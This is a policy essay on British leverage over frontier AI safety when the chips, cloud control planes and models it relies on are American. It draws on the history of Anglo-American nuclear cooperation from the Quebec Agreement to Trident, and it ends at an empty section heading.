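# How much say a middle power keeps over frontier AI safety when its compute is foreign-owned

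## What does a country depend on when its AI compute is foreign-owned?

The United Kingdom tests some of the world's most capable AI models before their developers release them. American companies make those models and also operate much of the computing power in Britain that could run them. Britain is a middle power, a state that has technical, economic or diplomatic weight but does not lead in frontier AI. How much say it keeps over the safety of the technology depends partly on law and diplomacy, and partly on who owns the machines, who can turn them off, and which government can order a shutdown.

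### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Its developer trains it by having computers process a huge quantity of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough of the right chips can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and it is foreign-owned when its owner or operator answers to another state's law, wherever the data centre is. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a national machine big enough for frontier training one year would soon be too small.

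The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send their requests to servers that the developer owns or rents. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough compute can download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the gap in capability between closed and open-weight models has narrowed sharply, but for now the models most skilled at exploiting software flaws are closed.

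Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its release. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this in Britain. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Territory, owners and chips

Politicians who promise "sovereign compute" often mean a data centre on national soil. Hawkins and colleagues split the idea into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. A country can host a lot of AI compute while foreign companies own the data centres or supply the chips.

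ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of the data centres of nine large cloud providers, companies that rent out computing over the internet, which together hold about 70% of the world market. The providers had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres, and 132 of these contained AI accelerators, the specialised chips that AI needs. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries (34 in the version Deloitte quotes). Only 24 of the countries had chips suitable for training; the other nine could only run models trained elsewhere. The United States had 26 of the AI regions, China 22 and the countries of the European Union 27.

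At the second level, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres on their own soil that belonged to a domestically owned provider. None of the nine companies is British, so Britain could not have qualified. The census leaves out small local providers and anything outside public clouds, such as a university's supercomputer. At the level of chips, almost every country depends on foreign suppliers. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic built on the Oxford data, puts the American chipmakers' share above 95%, and the United States and China are the only countries with suppliers of their own.

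An operator's nationality matters because a state can give orders to its own citizens and companies abroad (the nationality principle), as well as govern what happens on its soil (the territorial principle). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the nationality principle would give a government power over data centres in other countries. It covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States and identifies the operator of each. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share by value is 56%.

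These numbers are rough because data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they use money as a proxy for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Richardson and colleagues also warn that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. Still, nearly half is a large share of foreign infrastructure for one government to have a legal claim over.

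### Five places where the supply can stop

For the practical matter of who could cut off whom, it helps to separate five layers.

Land and electricity come under British law. Ministers and local councils decide on planning permission, and a data centre also needs a grid connection to operate. The government has treated data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, and it can also speed up their approval. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*, from informationmatters, reports that by July 2026 the government had moved three schemes, including a 300-megawatt campus at Ebbsfleet, into the planning regime for nationally significant projects. Refusing planning permission or a grid connection prevents a new data centre from opening, but stopping one that already runs would take an emergency power or a court order.

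The owner of a data centre often owns none of the servers in it. CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026) found that 65% of Britain's data-centre sites are "carrier-neutral colocation", where the landlord provides space, cooling and power and the tenants bring their own machines. The landlord can end a lease or cut the power. British law applies to the building, and if the landlord's parent company is foreign, the law of the parent's home state applies too.

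The cloud operator runs the servers through a control plane, the software that checks who a user is, assigns machines, starts and stops jobs and installs updates. An operator can run this software from another country. The Oxford engineer Amro Awad told British MPs in July 2026 that if the foreign operators or their governments restricted access, the physical servers in British data centres "could become unusable". Nobody in the building would be able to start a job, even though the chips were intact. An American operator is subject to American law even when its premises are in Britain and subject to British law.

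A chip that has already arrived keeps working without anyone's permission. American export law governs the sale of the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of them, so a country that was cut off would first notice missing replacements and cancelled orders. Owning the machines outright therefore gives a country some security, but S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* points out that it also takes a large investment and makes operations more complicated.

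The model developer has the most direct control over a closed model. It can close one customer's account, block a whole country, change the model or withdraw it from everyone, wherever the servers are. An American developer answers to American law first, and to British law to the extent that it has staff, assets or customers in Britain.

A country that buys independence at one of these layers tends to remain dependent at another. A national data centre built to escape American cloud companies still uses American chips, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* concludes that such projects shift dependence from one layer of American technology to another. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reaches a similar conclusion about the "sovereign" packages that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell to governments. These packages give a country more control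 over infrastructure, data and local use, but they often change the form of its dependence without removing it.

### How much of the compute in Britain is British

The main public machine is Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs. The American firm HPE supplied the system, which cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA 'Isambard-AI' Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025) and the official page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips. The two form the core of the AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing for British researchers and small companies. Together they reach about 23 AI exaflops, or 23 billion billion calculations a second at the low precision that is enough for AI work. As of April 2026, neither machine had grown since its launch the previous July, according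 to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though the government plans a twentyfold expansion by 2030. Cambridge has since opened Zenith, which uses AMD chips, according to IET's *UK sovereign AI lab to be hosted at the University of Cambridge*.

All of these machines are British by territory and by operator. Every accelerator in them comes from an American company.

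Private capacity is far larger and much harder to sort by nationality. CITP, a trade policy research centre, counts 348 live data centres of all kinds, with about 2.0 gigawatts of electrical capacity. Another 0.87 gigawatts are under construction and 10.88 gigawatts are announced or permitted. There are 117 operators, but the top ten groups hold about three-fifths of the capacity. CITP describes the stock as almost entirely controlled by a few global companies, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google operating a large share. Most of this capacity is used for ordinary computing for banks, shops and websites.

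Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity and has sovereign control of about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access...* (2026). On those figures, Britain would control about one-fortieth of the AI compute on its soil. The School's announcement gives no method for either figure, and the ratio depends heavily on what "sovereign control" includes, so it is better evidence of the rough scale of British control than of the exact share.

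American companies have promised much more. ITPro's *Can the UK achieve AI sovereignty?* lists a £22 billion pledge from Microsoft, including a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips, and an £11 billion plan by Nvidia to place 120,000 of its chips in Britain by the end of 2026. Those 120,000 chips would be about 22 times the number in Isambard-AI.

The two best-publicised projects have both run into trouble, and both involve Nscale, a British data-centre company backed by Nvidia. One is Stargate UK, the British branch of OpenAI's worldwide building programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* said in September 2025 that the company would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with the potential for 31,000 later, at sites that included Cobalt Park in north-east England. On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, saying it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation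 and the cost of energy" allowed (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). In July the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited the main site before the announcement (Stan, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, 2026). It also found that £20 billion of the £30 billion "potential" investment advertised by the government was hypothetical (Phoenix, 2026). OpenAI responded by repeating its April statement, so the project was still on hold.

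The other project is at Loughton in Essex, where Microsoft had agreed to lease capacity from Nscale. The plan was for 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). That is more than four times the number in Isambard-AI. Microsoft left the deal in October 2026, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) reported. The grid connection had slipped to the 2030s. Nscale says it remains committed to the site, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026).

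In both cases, the companies changed their minds without an American government order, and electricity was a major reason. Britain does control the land and power layer, but that layer is currently the one in shortest supply. A state's right to refuse data centres gives it little bargaining power if it cannot connect them to the grid.

### What American law can compel

Two American legal instruments apply to computing in Britain. The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, forces companies to hand over data, and export controls forbid them to supply certain things.

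The CLOUD Act requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to produce customer data in their "possession, custody, or control" when American authorities make a valid legal demand, even if the data is stored outside the United States. Uptime Institute (2025), which quotes the text, notes that the law binds only organisations that operate in the United States. That includes every large American cloud company, and it may well include a British one with an American branch. American judges can set an order aside in narrow cases where it would make the provider break the law of a country that has an agreement under the Act. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and gave British investigators a matching route to data that American companies hold.

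If AISI kept its test questions and results with an American cloud company, an American order could in principle cover them. Encryption helps if only the customer holds the keys, but it helps less with a live AI service, because the server normally has to decrypt a request to answer it. The CLOUD Act is a power to obtain information. It doesn't authorize anyone to turn off a British hospital's software, so accounts of digital sovereignty that treat it as a "kill switch" are citing the wrong law.

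US export controls cover advanced chips, software and technical knowledge. They still apply when American goods move from one foreign country to another, and they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. Until 2026, the argument over AI was mainly about chips, which customs officers can stop at a border. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied the controls to models, ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of them. To be sure of complying, Anthropic suspended access for every customer. Export law has little power over chips that a buyer has already installed. Richardson and colleagues suggest that American cloud operators could fill this gap, since the operator of a data centre abroad can still refuse to let someone use the chips inside it.

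### One model in one English data centre

Suppose a British bank relies on a closed American model that runs in a data centre in Slough. Four parties could interrupt the service: the British property company that owns the building, the American cloud company that runs the servers, the chip supplier, Nvidia, and the model's developer in San Francisco.

| Who acts | What it could stop | How | How fast |
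|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | One account, all British customers, or the model everywhere | Cancelling access keys, blocking a region, withdrawing the model | Minutes |
| The cloud operator | Any or all of the work on its servers in Slough | The control plane | Minutes to hours |
| The American government | Supply of the model to foreigners; future chips | An export control order to the companies | About a day for the model; months for the effect on chips |
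| The British government | The data centre's operation, or the sale of the service in Britain | Court orders, regulators' notices, new legislation | Days in an emergency; otherwise months or years |

The times for the two companies are how fast they could technically withdraw, though their contracts would normally require them to give notice, at least for an ordinary withdrawal. The time for the American government is based on the June order, which came three days after the launch of one of the models it covered.

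The British government can shut down a data centre in Britain, but a bank that uses a model hosted there does not depend on that building. If a court closed the Slough site, the developer could serve the bank from Ireland or Virginia within hours, given spare capacity there. To keep a dangerous model away from British users, the government would have to act against the service itself, wherever the servers were, and the model would still be on sale in the rest of the world. Seizing the machines would achieve little more than closing the site, because the weights on them would probably be encrypted, with the developer or operator holding the keys.

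An American order isn't limited by geography in this way, because it goes to the company, which can carry it out everywhere at once. Firms can resist such orders, and RUSI records that Microsoft has publicly promised Europeans it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their cloud services. But unless a judge suspends the order, the company has to obey it while the case goes on.

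*UK Sovereign AI*, by the University of Bristol, says that renting AI from abroad leaves "the off switch" with someone else. The university has an interest in this argument because it runs Isambard-AI. The claim is true, though Britain also has an off switch. In the Slough case, it has no way to keep the service on.

If Isambard-AI runs an open-weight model, the university has its own copy and its own operators, so no developer can withdraw the model and no order from Washington can erase it. Britain still depends on others for spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips, but losing these would take effect slowly. It also gives up whatever advantage the best closed models have at the time, and nobody, in London or anywhere else, can recall the open model if a later test finds something dangerous in it. This trade-off is worth considering for a government that cares mainly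 about continuity of supply, but the safety risk is a serious objection for one that cares mainly about safety.

### Testing, regulation and veto

A country that depends on another state for technology it cannot soon replace is the junior partner in the relationship. It may want to keep several kinds of influence, which people often conflate in public debate.

Testing is the ability to examine a model independently, early enough and closely enough for the findings to matter. A country needs little compute of its own for this, because a tester in London can send questions to a model in Oregon. It does need permission, which can cover using the same service as customers, using the model with its safeguards removed, or examining its weights. The terms used to describe access are vague. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but,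 as RUSI points out, does not define it.

Regulation is the power to set rules for companies and penalise those that break them. Britain can regulate a foreign developer to the extent that the developer wants something in Britain, such as customers, staff or a data centre. A regulator can make testing compulsory, and the EU's AI Act already gives a public office the power to demand information and carry out evaluations. A company might still leave rather than comply.

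A veto is a right or practical ability to stop a release, a use or an operation. A right to be informed or consulted is not a veto, even if the partner listens. A veto may also cover some actions and not others. Britain might be able to block the sale of a model to British users, or the use of British data centres to run it, but have no means of preventing its release in the United States, so a developer could release a model there even if AISI had just found a grave fault in it.

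Operational independence, the reverse of a veto, is the ability to keep using a system without another state's permission, even when that state supplies and maintains it. A country can have either one without the other, and in the Slough case Britain has a partial veto but no independence.

### Four questions for comparing cases

Britain has been a junior partner before, in deals over nuclear weapons, American air bases, Chinese telecoms equipment and American fighter aircraft. The technologies have little in common, but we can still compare the bargains by asking the same questions about each.

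1. Was the right written down, and did it bind the stronger side? A treaty, a contract, a memorandum and a habit of consultation all look alike while relations are good. Stargate UK shows how little a text can commit its signatory to, since a company that has undertaken to "explore" taking 8,000 chips breaks no promise by taking none.

2. Who could switch the technology off, and how quickly? A cut-off that takes effect in minutes leaves the weaker side no time to bargain or find a substitute. If the effect takes years, as with a halt to spare parts, there is time for both, and the threat is worth correspondingly less.

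3. What was the outside option, meaning what the weaker side could fall back on if the supplier refused? Say that access to a frontier model is worth 10 to Britain on some scale. With an open-weight substitute worth 8, a threat of withdrawal puts 2 at risk, and British ministers can afford to be stubborn. With a substitute worth 1 it puts 9 at risk. The supplier has an outside option too, and if it would hardly notice the loss of British customers and British testers, Britain has little leverage, or power to change what the supplier does by making refusal costly. Brookings (2026) regards complete self-sufficiency in AI as out of reach for almost any country and recommends "managed interdependence", which in practice means working on the outside option one layer at a time, with more suppliers and with systems that can move between them.

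4. What did using the right cost? A state may hold a perfectly good right and never dare to exercise it. The price can be lost access, trade retaliation or an investment that goes elsewhere, and it is hard to measure, because a company that leaves will give whichever reason suits it. OpenAI named both regulation and energy costs when it paused Stargate UK, at a time when, as Bloomberg noted, it was also reining in its spending ahead of a stock-market listing. Ministers who count the whole loss as the price of regulation will overestimate what a new rule would cost them.

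## How did Britain lose its veto over the atomic bomb and win back cooperation?

From August 1943 until January 1948, Britain had a written veto over American use of the atomic bomb. British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, which helped persuade the United States to build one. By 1943 the United States was paying for most of the work and had begun to withhold information from Britain. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, went to Quebec that summer to get Britain back into the project.

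### What Roosevelt and Churchill signed

On 19 August 1943, Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the agreement reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", which gave each country a veto. Neither country would pass information about the bomb to a third without the other's agreement. Because the Americans were bearing most of the cost, Churchill also let the president decide what commercial benefit Britain could draw from atomic energy after the war.

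A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work. Scientists in the two countries working on the same subject would have "full and effective interchange". But Britain mostly lacked knowledge of how to design and run large plants, and the committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing it. Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department paper, later argued that the agreement's sole object had been to finish the bomb as early as possible during the war.

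Churchill got a broader promise a year later at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In an aide-mémoire, a short note of their agreement, the two leaders provided for full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" after the defeat of Japan, until both governments chose to end it. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible officials in Washington had no authenticated copy. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photograph of the page. Churchill assured him in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* that a trusted officer had flown it out.

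Neither document bound Congress. Under the American constitution, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make lesser agreements alone, but American officials must follow any later law that conflicts with them. Churchill told the House of Commons in 1954 that the Quebec Agreement had been too secret to reveal to Parliament, so "the question of ratification did not arise here or in the United States" (Hansard, 1954). Even a ratified treaty would have given Britain limited protection, because American courts let a later statute override an earlier treaty, but senators would at least have known about the commitment they were overriding.

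### The one time Washington asked

The American government respected the consent clause while the war lasted. In April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative on the committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July. Three days later, at the Pentagon, Wilson stated that Britain "concurred in the use of the T. A. weapon against Japan", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). "T. A." stood for Tube Alloys, the British code name for the project. Hymans (2009) points out in *Britain and Hiroshima* that this blanket consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might choose.

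The official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought that Britain agreed so readily to the bomb's use because its leaders knew their opinion hardly counted and hoped that raising no difficulties would win them cooperation after the war. Most later accounts, including John Baylis's history of Anglo-American defence relations, followed Gowing. Hymans disputes that the government calmly deferred. Churchill had kept the full Cabinet and the chiefs of staff from knowing much about the project. When Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of it, asked to inform more people, Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Anderson had doubts about using the bomb, as did Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, who on his own initiative raised with Stimson the idea of giving Japan 48 hours' warning.

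Britain never refused, so nobody can know whether President Harry Truman would have accepted a refusal. Gowing and Ehrman are probably right that an outright refusal was out of the question. But a right of consent also gives its holder a chance to attach conditions, such as Halifax's warning, and Churchill's secrecy left almost nobody in London able to propose one.

### How the exchange of information stopped

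In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a one-page memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Negotiators then failed to turn it into a working agreement. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel an atomic bomb, and the Americans were reluctant to help build them in a country so exposed to attack. They also argued that the United Nations Charter would require them to register, and so publish, any new agreement.

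By April 1946 the talks had broken down. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on sharing information, which would benefit Britain. Truman replied that the phrase he had signed covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain build and run a plutonium plant. Although Arneson's account of these months was written by an American for American officials, it supports the main British grievance, that Washington was withholding what Britain most needed before Congress had passed any law.

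Congress then made the refusal a legal duty. Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a bill to move the atomic programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and his first version allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. Congress tightened the bill during a scandal over a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist. Under the version Truman signed in August 1946, passing on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information, could carry the death penalty, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The law, usually called the McMahon Act, made no exception for Britain.

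Churchill showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy on 8 January 1952. A few weeks later, The Spectator (1952) reported the senator's regret that Congress had framed the Act without full knowledge of the wartime agreements. Secrecy was probably not the only reason Britain lost its rights, though. By 1947, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper knew about the Quebec Agreement, and they wanted the government to get rid of the consent clause.

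### The trade of January 1948

Uranium ore gave Britain better leverage than the veto clause did. Since July 1946, Britain and the United States had split new supplies equally, most of them from the Belgian Congo. Britain's programme was still small, so ore piled up in Britain, reaching about 3,200 tons by the end of 1947, while the American programme was running short. State Department minutes from January 1948 record an official telling his colleagues that without the new arrangement, the Atomic Energy Commission would have had to close some of its operations.

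The Americans had greater leverage. Britain was short of dollars and was counting on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for European recovery, which Congress had not yet approved. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records a meeting in November 1947 at which Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, set out his aims for the coming talks, including scrapping the consent clause and moving most of the British ore to North America. Vandenberg, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, said he would propose conditions on aid to Britain if Lovett failed.

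When the talks opened on 10 December, Lovett told the British that Washington had brought the talks forward to keep the subject out of the congressional debate on aid, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). The British must have understood the implication. Their delegates had come with Cabinet instructions not to ship any ore, but they went home halfway through to consult and came back ready to settle. Lovett credited frank talk about Western security for the change, but the aid bill must have weighed on British ministers too.

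The settlement, an interim arrangement known as the modus vivendi, took effect on 7 January 1948. It ended the British veto by declaring all earlier atomic agreements between the three governments, with a few exceptions, "null and of no effect". The United States would receive all the uranium the Congo produced in 1948 and 1949, and could draw on Britain's unallocated stock if American reserves fell below an agreed level. The American requirement was 2,547 tons a year. Britain could keep 2,030 tons to cover its needs through 1949, including enough to load two reactors.

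In return, Britain got an exchange of information, but only in areas the committee would choose and only as far as each country's laws allowed. The McMahon Act therefore limited what Britain could receive. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Lovett (1948) told a closed session of the congressional atomic energy committee that the information arrangement seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". Nine areas were open for exchange, and Arneson later conceded that Washington interpreted them more narrowly than London wanted.

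Britain may have settled for too little. It was sensible for its negotiators to give up a veto they could hardly have enforced and ore they did not yet need, while keeping the ore for the two reactors that would make plutonium for a British bomb. But the surplus ore was the one thing the United States could not quickly get elsewhere, and once the Americans had it, Britain had little leverage to get better terms.

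### The bomb Britain built alone

Attlee and a small group of ministers had already decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, without telling the full Cabinet. Britain formally notified Washington on 19 March 1948, ten weeks after the modus vivendi. The diplomat who delivered the notice, Donald Maclean, had also served as a secretary to the Combined Policy Committee and was secretly a Soviet agent.

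After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, Britain and the United States discussed a much closer partnership, in which most production would stay in North America and Britain would receive some American-made bombs. In February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb in both countries and passed its secrets to Moscow. *Atomic Shield*, the American official history by Hewlett and Duncan, covers the end of the talks under the heading "Fuchs and failure". In October 1951 Congress loosened the law slightly with *Public Law 235*, which let the government share some restricted data with other nations, but not weapon designs.

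Britain wanted to test its bomb at an American site, where the instruments and support were already in place. Talks in 1950 and 1951 produced no terms that both governments could accept, so Britain turned to Australia. On 3 October 1952 the first British bomb exploded inside the hull of an old frigate off the Montebello Islands, with a yield equivalent to about 25,000 tons of TNT.

Many people expected this to change American policy. *Sharing Atom Secrets*, a newspaper article from that month, called it almost certain that Congress would now amend the McMahon Act. Four weeks later the United States tested a thermonuclear (hydrogen) device, which uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light atoms and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb. Its yield was about 10 megatons, some 400 times that of the British bomb. Britain had only caught up with the American weapons of 1945,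 and Congress saw little reason to share newer ones. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 allowed the US government to tell allies about the size and effects of its weapons, but not their designs.

The Cabinet agreed in July 1954 to develop a hydrogen bomb. The tests took place at Malden Island and Christmas Island in the central Pacific.

| Date | Event | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1957 | First test of a British thermonuclear design | 0.3 megatons |
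| 31 May 1957 | Test of a large fission bomb | 0.72 megatons |
| 19 June 1957 | Second thermonuclear design | 0.2 megatons |
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite | |
| 25 October 1957 | President Dwight Eisenhower undertakes to ask Congress to amend the Act | |
| 8 November 1957 | Grapple X, the first fully successful British hydrogen bomb | 1.8 megatons |
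| 28 April 1958 | Grapple Y, the largest British test | About 3 megatons |
| 2 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the amendment | |
| 3 July 1958 | The two governments sign the Mutual Defence Agreement | |
| August and September 1958 | Grapple Z, four further tests | Up to about 1 megaton |

The Mutual Defence Agreement came into force on 4 August 1958. It let Britain and the United States exchange the design information that the McMahon Act had blocked twelve years earlier. It also became the basis of their later nuclear partnership and of Britain's purchases of American missiles.

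### Did the tests buy the access?

The usual lesson is that Britain regained cooperation by showing it could manage without American help. The best evidence is a 1958 law in which Congress allowed the exchange of weapon designs only with a country that had made "substantial progress" in developing its own atomic weapons. Britain was the only ally that met this condition. The rule makes sense because telling a partner something it has already worked out gives little away, and a partner with its own laboratories may have something to offer in return.

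The dates fit the lesson less well. The 1952 test brought no such change in nearly six years. Eisenhower made his promise to Harold Macmillan, then prime minister, in October 1957, three weeks after Sputnik and two weeks before Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November. The British press had reported the May and June tests as hydrogen bombs, and some people in Washington may have believed it. But the November test cannot have caused the promise. It more likely helped in Congress the following spring and in settling how much the Americans would share.

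Sputnik better explains the timing. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States, and many Americans concluded that they had been wasting the talents of allied scientists. But the scare doesn't explain why only Britain benefited, since France, West Germany and Italy had scientists too.

American bases probably gave Washington a reason to keep Britain content, but hosting bases did not get any other country access to weapon designs. This matters most to a country with little to offer except territory. In 1951 McMahon warned Truman that the bases "would loom as a dominant factor" in a broad negotiation with Churchill, and in 1957 the United States also wanted British sites for missiles that could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil. Yet American bombers had been flying from British airfields since 1948, and that had not given Britain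 access to the designs. Italy and Turkey later accepted American missiles, and neither received weapon designs.

Eisenhower's views mattered too. He had commanded British forces in the war and thought the McMahon Act had treated an ally badly. Churchill still resented it, and before the two leaders met in Bermuda in December 1953, a British diplomat told the State Department that Churchill was "still very much rankled". But in almost five years as president before his promise to Macmillan, Eisenhower had obtained only the limited changes of 1954.

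So none of the four explanations is enough alone. Britain's weapons programme made it eligible, Sputnik made Congress willing to act, and Eisenhower was ready to ask. France tested a bomb in February 1960 and did not get a comparable agreement, which is partial evidence that a country also needed Washington's trust. Canada is a clearer test of whether trust was enough without a bomb. It had sat on the Combined Policy Committee from the start and was as close an ally as any, but it never received the access to weapon designs that Britain won in 1958.

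### The four questions

The Quebec Agreement's written consent clause bound the American president enough that his officials asked Britain's permission in 1945, but it did not bind Congress. The 1958 agreement was more secure because Congress had changed the law first and then had about a month in which it could block the text. In this respect, a testing arrangement between two government agencies today would be closer to the Quebec Agreement. Britain never got its veto back. Truman told Attlee in December 1950 that he would not use the bomb without consulting Britain, but he refused to put even that promise in writing (Jessup, 1950, *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*).

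American officials could stop the flow of information to Britain simply by not answering letters. Britain had no bomb yet, so losing the information did not disable anything. Britain had to spend years repeating research, which gave it time to build a substitute. Britain could have withheld its ore just as easily, and American plants would have run short within a year or two.

Going on without the United States was a poor option for Britain in 1943, because a separate programme would have competed with the war for men and materials. It was still a poor option in 1948, when the reactors were unfinished and the Treasury needed American aid. By 1958 Britain could have gone on alone with bombs of its own design. Reaching that point took almost eleven years, from Attlee's decision to build a bomb to the test of November 1957, and for most of that time the United States was advancing faster than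 Britain could.

Britain never refused consent, so it never learned what a refusal would lead to. Merely holding the veto offended US senators who had a say over Marshall aid, and Britain had to give it up.

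## How independent is a British deterrent built on American missiles?

The 1958 agreement gave Britain American help with its warheads. Britain also came to rely on missiles bought from the United States to carry them, and its politicians have argued ever since about whether such a force is independent, often meaning different things by the word. Britain has operational independence because it can fire the missiles without American permission. But since the 1960s it has not had independence of supply, the ability to keep building, repairing and replacing them without another state's help.

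Britain is buying at least 12 American F-35A aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission. British pilots will fly them, but the bombs would be American and would remain under American control, according to *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a Ministry of Defence guide from August 2026. Unlike with the submarines, a prime minister could not order their use alone.

### From Skybolt to Polaris

In the late 1950s, Soviet air defences were making it harder for British bombers to reach their targets. Britain was developing its own land-based missile, Blue Streak, but it was expensive, and it took so long to fuel that a surprise attack might have destroyed it on the ground. In March 1960 Eisenhower offered Macmillan an alternative called Skybolt, a missile with a range of about 1,150 miles that a bomber could launch from outside the defences. In return, the United States got a base for its missile submarines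 at Holy Loch, near Glasgow. Macmillan's government cancelled Blue Streak the next month.

The United States had agreed to sell Britain Skybolt if the project succeeded. But the missile's early test flights failed, its costs rose, and the United States already had better missiles on land and in submarines. In December 1962 President John F. Kennedy's administration decided to cancel it. The decision made financial sense for the Americans, but it left Britain with nothing to replace its bombers' existing weapons. Some American officials wanted Britain to give up its nuclear force, but the case for cancellation did not depend on that wish.

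Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas later that month. Kennedy offered to split the cost of finishing Skybolt. Macmillan refused because the Americans had just said publicly that the missile was not worth having. He asked instead for Polaris, the missile that American submarines carried. He had no substitute of his own, but he had some leverage because the Americans were already using Holy Loch and a public breach could have brought down a friendly government.

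On 21 December the two leaders agreed that the United States would supply Polaris missiles without warheads, and that Britain would build the warheads and submarines. Britain would assign the force to NATO and use it to defend the alliance, except where the British government "may decide that supreme national interests are at stake". This exception is valuable because the Nassau terms let Britain alone judge whether an emergency is grave enough, whereas the Quebec Agreement had required each country to get the other's consent.

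The Nassau deal hurt Britain in Europe. In January 1963 President Charles de Gaulle of France vetoed Britain's entry into the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, partly because he thought Britain too dependent on the United States. He might well have done so without the deal, but it was a fresh example of that dependence.

The Polaris Sales Agreement of 6 April 1963 turned the Nassau terms into a contract between governments. Britain paid for the missiles, plus 5% of their price toward American development costs. It built four submarines, each carrying 16 missiles, and the first went on patrol in 1968.

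### What Chevaline cost

The US Navy soon began replacing Polaris with a newer missile. Britain kept Polaris but feared that the Soviet defences around Moscow could stop it, so in the 1970s it developed its own upgrade, Chevaline. This replaced each missile's three warheads with two, hardened against radiation, and a set of decoys. The decoys were meant to give Soviet defenders more objects than they could shoot down and prevent them from telling which were warheads.

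The 1972 estimate for the project was £175 million. In January 1980 the defence secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that the cost had reached about £1 billion. Four governments had kept the project secret until then. British prices roughly tripled in those years, so inflation explains much, but not all, of the increase.

Even at that price, Chevaline left Britain dependent on American supply, because it still flew on an American missile and Britain tested its warhead in Nevada. It also gave Britain a version of Polaris that no other navy used. When the rocket motors aged, Britain had to pay for American manufacturers to start making them again.

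In 1980, Margaret Thatcher's government chose the first version of Trident, the C4, as Britain's next missile. After the US Navy brought forward its move to the larger D5, Britain switched to it in 1982, mainly to avoid being the only user of an old missile again. The two governments extended the Polaris Sales Agreement to cover the D5, which went to sea on British submarines in 1994.

### Who supplies what today

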